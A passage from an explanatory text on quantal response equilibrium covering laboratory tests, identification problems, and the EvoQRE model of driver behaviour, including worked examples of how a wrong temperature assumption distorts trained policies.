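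Short records make the temperature hard to estimate even when the model is right. Turocy simulated 100 records of 50 rounds each at a true temperature of 0.67. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to infinity.

The temperature also varies between games. It was about 0.77 cents in a four-action game run by Barry O'Neill and 4 cents in a five-action game run by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. As a share of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, these temperatures are 8% and 35%, compared with 49%, 57% and 27% in the first three rows of the table. The matching game's threshold for a unique logit equilibrium is 50%, so it would have several equilibria at all of these relative temperatures except 57%.

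Westveld and Hoff (2010) found a similar effect of experience in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. A logit model fitted students' choices better when its choice probabilities could change with repeated play.

### Can quantal response be wrong?

A quantal response model's good fit to one game may be very weak evidence for the model. Quantal response adds random noise to the payoff of each action and assumes that players choose the action with the highest total. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that for any one-round game and any choice probabilities that are all positive, there is a distribution of noise with an average of zero that reproduces those probabilities. This remains true if the noise must be independent across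 actions, or if it must have the same distribution for every action. It fails only when the model imposes both conditions or another restriction of similar strength.

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) give an example in which a player chooses between options worth 1 and 2. The player sees the better option's value without noise. The noise on the worse option's value is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. The worse option therefore seems to be worth 3 90% of the time, and the player picks it whenever it does.

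Experimenters know the payoffs, so the theorem mainly affects how they should interpret a good fit. It is a more serious problem for someone trying to infer payoffs. Haile and colleagues point out that if known payoffs don't restrict behaviour, play in a single game may contain no information about unknown payoffs.

The logit formula does impose both conditions, but it can still fit nearly anything in a small game if the temperature is free. Suppose that both hunters in the stag hunt choose stag with probability $x$. Hare is then worth $2-3x$ more than stag, and the logit formula requires

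$$\log\frac{1-x}{x}=\frac{2-3x}{\lambda}$$

Some positive temperature satisfies this for every $x$ below 1/2 or above 2/3. Only frequencies between those two values would count against the model.

Goeree and colleagues respond by restricting the choice probabilities directly. In a "regular" equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same. The 90% example violates the first condition. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) add in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the model is testable even in one game if the noise is independent and identically distributed, the standard assumption in applied work.

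Comparisons between games are more demanding, because the same noise has to explain all of them. The 2018 paper describes using the same noise across games as normal practice, but Haile and colleagues had found that researchers typically estimated a new temperature for each version of a game. They also cite a formal test that rejected a fixed noise distribution, and a study by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong in which a fixed distribution predicted play across games poorly. Refitting is a reasonable way to describe an experiment, but an analyst moving payoffs to a new environment can't do it, since there is no play there to fit yet.

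The effect of training a policy at a lower temperature also depends on what the noise in people's choices represents. Liu and Maccheroni distinguish models in which each person chooses optimally given private tastes from models in which people make mistakes. A lower temperature reduces mistakes if the noise comes from them, but makes the policy ignore things that people care about if the noise comes from tastes.

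### A test across four games

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, compare games without assuming the logit formula or any other particular noise distribution. They assume only that the distribution stays the same when payoffs change. If an action's expected payoff moves from $u_j$ to $u_j'$ between two games, and its probability from $\pi_j$ to $\pi_j'$, quantal response then implies

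$$\sum_j (u_j'-u_j)(\pi_j'-\pi_j)\ge 0$$

Probability must, on the whole, move towards actions whose payoffs have improved. Similar inequalities apply to cycles of three and four games, making 40 in total across the two roles.

The researchers recruited 96 students in California and paid them according to their scores. In each game, two players each choose card 1, card 2 or a joker. In the basic version, the row player gets 30 points and the column player 10 if both choose the joker or if they choose different number cards. Otherwise the row player gets 10 and the column player 30. The other three games change only the row player's payoffs. Each student played 40 rounds in total, spread over two or four of the games, against a new random opponent each round.

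In the fourth game, the row player gets 20 points instead of 10 when both choose card 1. The published choice frequencies imply these average payoffs for the row player:

| Row player's choice | Average payoff | How often students chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | 17.8 | 47% |
| Card 2 | 19.7 | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 31% |

Students in the row role chose their best card, card 2, least often. The extra points seem to have drawn them to card 1. Column players also moved to card 1, since they win when both choose it, and that made card 2 the row player's best reply. Card 2 was worth 3.2 points more than in the basic game, but its share fell from 35% to 22%.

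Melo and colleagues reject quantal response when they pool all the students. The test statistic is 68.2, well above the 5% critical value of 30.0. All of the violations come from row players. In individual tests, 29 of the 96 students fail at the 5% level and 41 at the looser 20% level.

The individual results support the model less strongly than they appear to. The simulations that demonstrate the test's power use at least 1,000 rounds, but each student played only 40. The individual tests also check only whether a student responds sensibly to given opponents, not whether the student and those opponents are in equilibrium. However, the researchers deliberately avoided games that logit equilibrium was known to fit well, so the failure rate may be unusually high.

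An analyst who fits one temperature to thousands of drivers pools them. Melo and colleagues cite Russell Golman's result that a mixed population of quantal-response players may not behave like any single quantal-response player.

### A temperature for drivers

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies logit equilibrium to recorded traffic. Its data include 120,000 segments from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each 20 seconds long with up to eight road users, and 1,500 scenarios from the nuPlan driving benchmark. A pre-trained network simulates how scenes unfold, and the algorithm uses this simulation to train simulated drivers towards a logit equilibrium.

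The main measure is how improbable the recorded movements are under the model, in bits per action, so lower is better. EvoQRE scored 2.83. A game-based method that assumes perfectly rational drivers scored 3.44, and a model that simply copies the recorded drivers scored 3.45. VBD, a diffusion model that doesn't use an equilibrium, scored 2.87, and its difference from EvoQRE is within the variation between runs. Allowing for imperfect drivers clearly helps, but these figures don't show that doing so requires an equilibrium.

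Pham and colleagues also fit the temperature to human driving. As in the laboratory, the temperature depends on the situation. It averages about 0.14, but is 0.11 for merging on highways and 0.19 for left turns across traffic. Giving simulated drivers different temperatures improved the nuPlan score from 0.847 to 0.863.

However, EvoQRE takes the drivers' payoffs as given instead of inferring them, and doesn't state what they are. Without knowing their scale, it is hard to judge the temperature of 0.14, which is high if a typical decision is worth 0.1 and low if it is worth 10. It is also hard to judge the reported average gain from deviating, which rose from 0.031 to 0.048 with a more thorough search.

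The recordings also do little to pin the temperature down:

| Temperature | Bits per action | Scenes with a collision less than three seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.96 | 34.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.85 | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.81 | 14.7% |
| 0.067 | 2.88 | 8.1% |

The fit varies by 0.15 bits across these temperatures, while the share of dangerous scenes varies by a factor of four. Changing a smoothing setting in the measure shifts the scores by up to 0.15 bits but leaves the ranking of methods almost unchanged. Pham and colleagues don't report how many of the recorded scenes were this dangerous, which would have been a useful check.

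Such temperatures also do not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic games may have several logit equilibria. One condition they give for the entropy bonus to outweigh the payoffs is a temperature above $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. At $\gamma=0.9$, a temperature of 0.14 meets this condition only if every payoff is below 0.007 in absolute value.

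### When a new policy changes how others drive

Predicting recorded traffic is easier than predicting traffic that includes a new kind of car. In the game of Chicken described earlier, going straight is worth $1-10p$ more than swerving if the other driver goes straight with probability $p$. In the logit equilibrium at temperature 4, each driver goes straight 35% of the time.

A model that copies this frequency and a model with the correct payoffs fit the recordings equally well. Suppose an automated car always swerves. Going straight is then worth 1 more than swerving to the humans it meets, so logit drivers go straight 56% of the time. The car gets −1 each time they go straight, so its average payoff is −0.56, whereas the copying model predicts −0.35.

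In the card experiment, the column players were in much the same position as those humans, because their opponents' behaviour changed but their own payoffs did not. Their pooled choices violated none of the inequalities, which is somewhat encouraging. However, the students could learn over many rounds, while a driver may meet a given car only once.

EvoQRE has not been tested this way with real people. On nuPlan, the simulated drivers share the road with a standard automated planner, and the score measures how well the planner performs among them. When Pham and colleagues moved their simulated drivers to a different simulator, the collision rate rose only from 1.2% to 1.4%. This shows some robustness to the choice of simulator, but both simulators are models of traffic, and the researchers list trials with human drivers as future work.

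### The effect of a wrong temperature

An analyst who assumes the wrong temperature infers payoffs on the wrong scale. Suppose one action is truly worth 1 more than another and people choose between them at temperature 0.5, so they pick the worse action 12% of the time. The table shows what happens when the analyst infers the payoff difference under various assumed temperatures, then trains a more careful policy at temperature 0.2.

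| Assumed temperature | Inferred payoff difference | Worse action, trained at the assumed temperature | Worse action, trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 12% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1 | 12% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.0045% |

The mistake appears only when the temperature changes. The analyst can avoid it here by dividing the assumed temperature by a chosen factor instead of setting a fixed number. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.67% in every row.

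In a game, the wrong scale can also change the number of equilibria. Suppose the analyst of the Chicken recordings knows the relative payoffs but assumes a temperature of 8 instead of 4, which doubles the inferred payoffs, and then lowers the temperature to 2.5. With the true payoffs, the equilibrium would still be unique, and both drivers would go straight 31% of the time. With the doubled payoffs, training behaves as if the temperature were 1.25, and two equilibria appear in which one driver goes straight 67% of the time and the other 1%. If two cars that both learned to go straight 67% of the time meet at a junction, they crash 45% of the time, compared with 9% under the correct scale.
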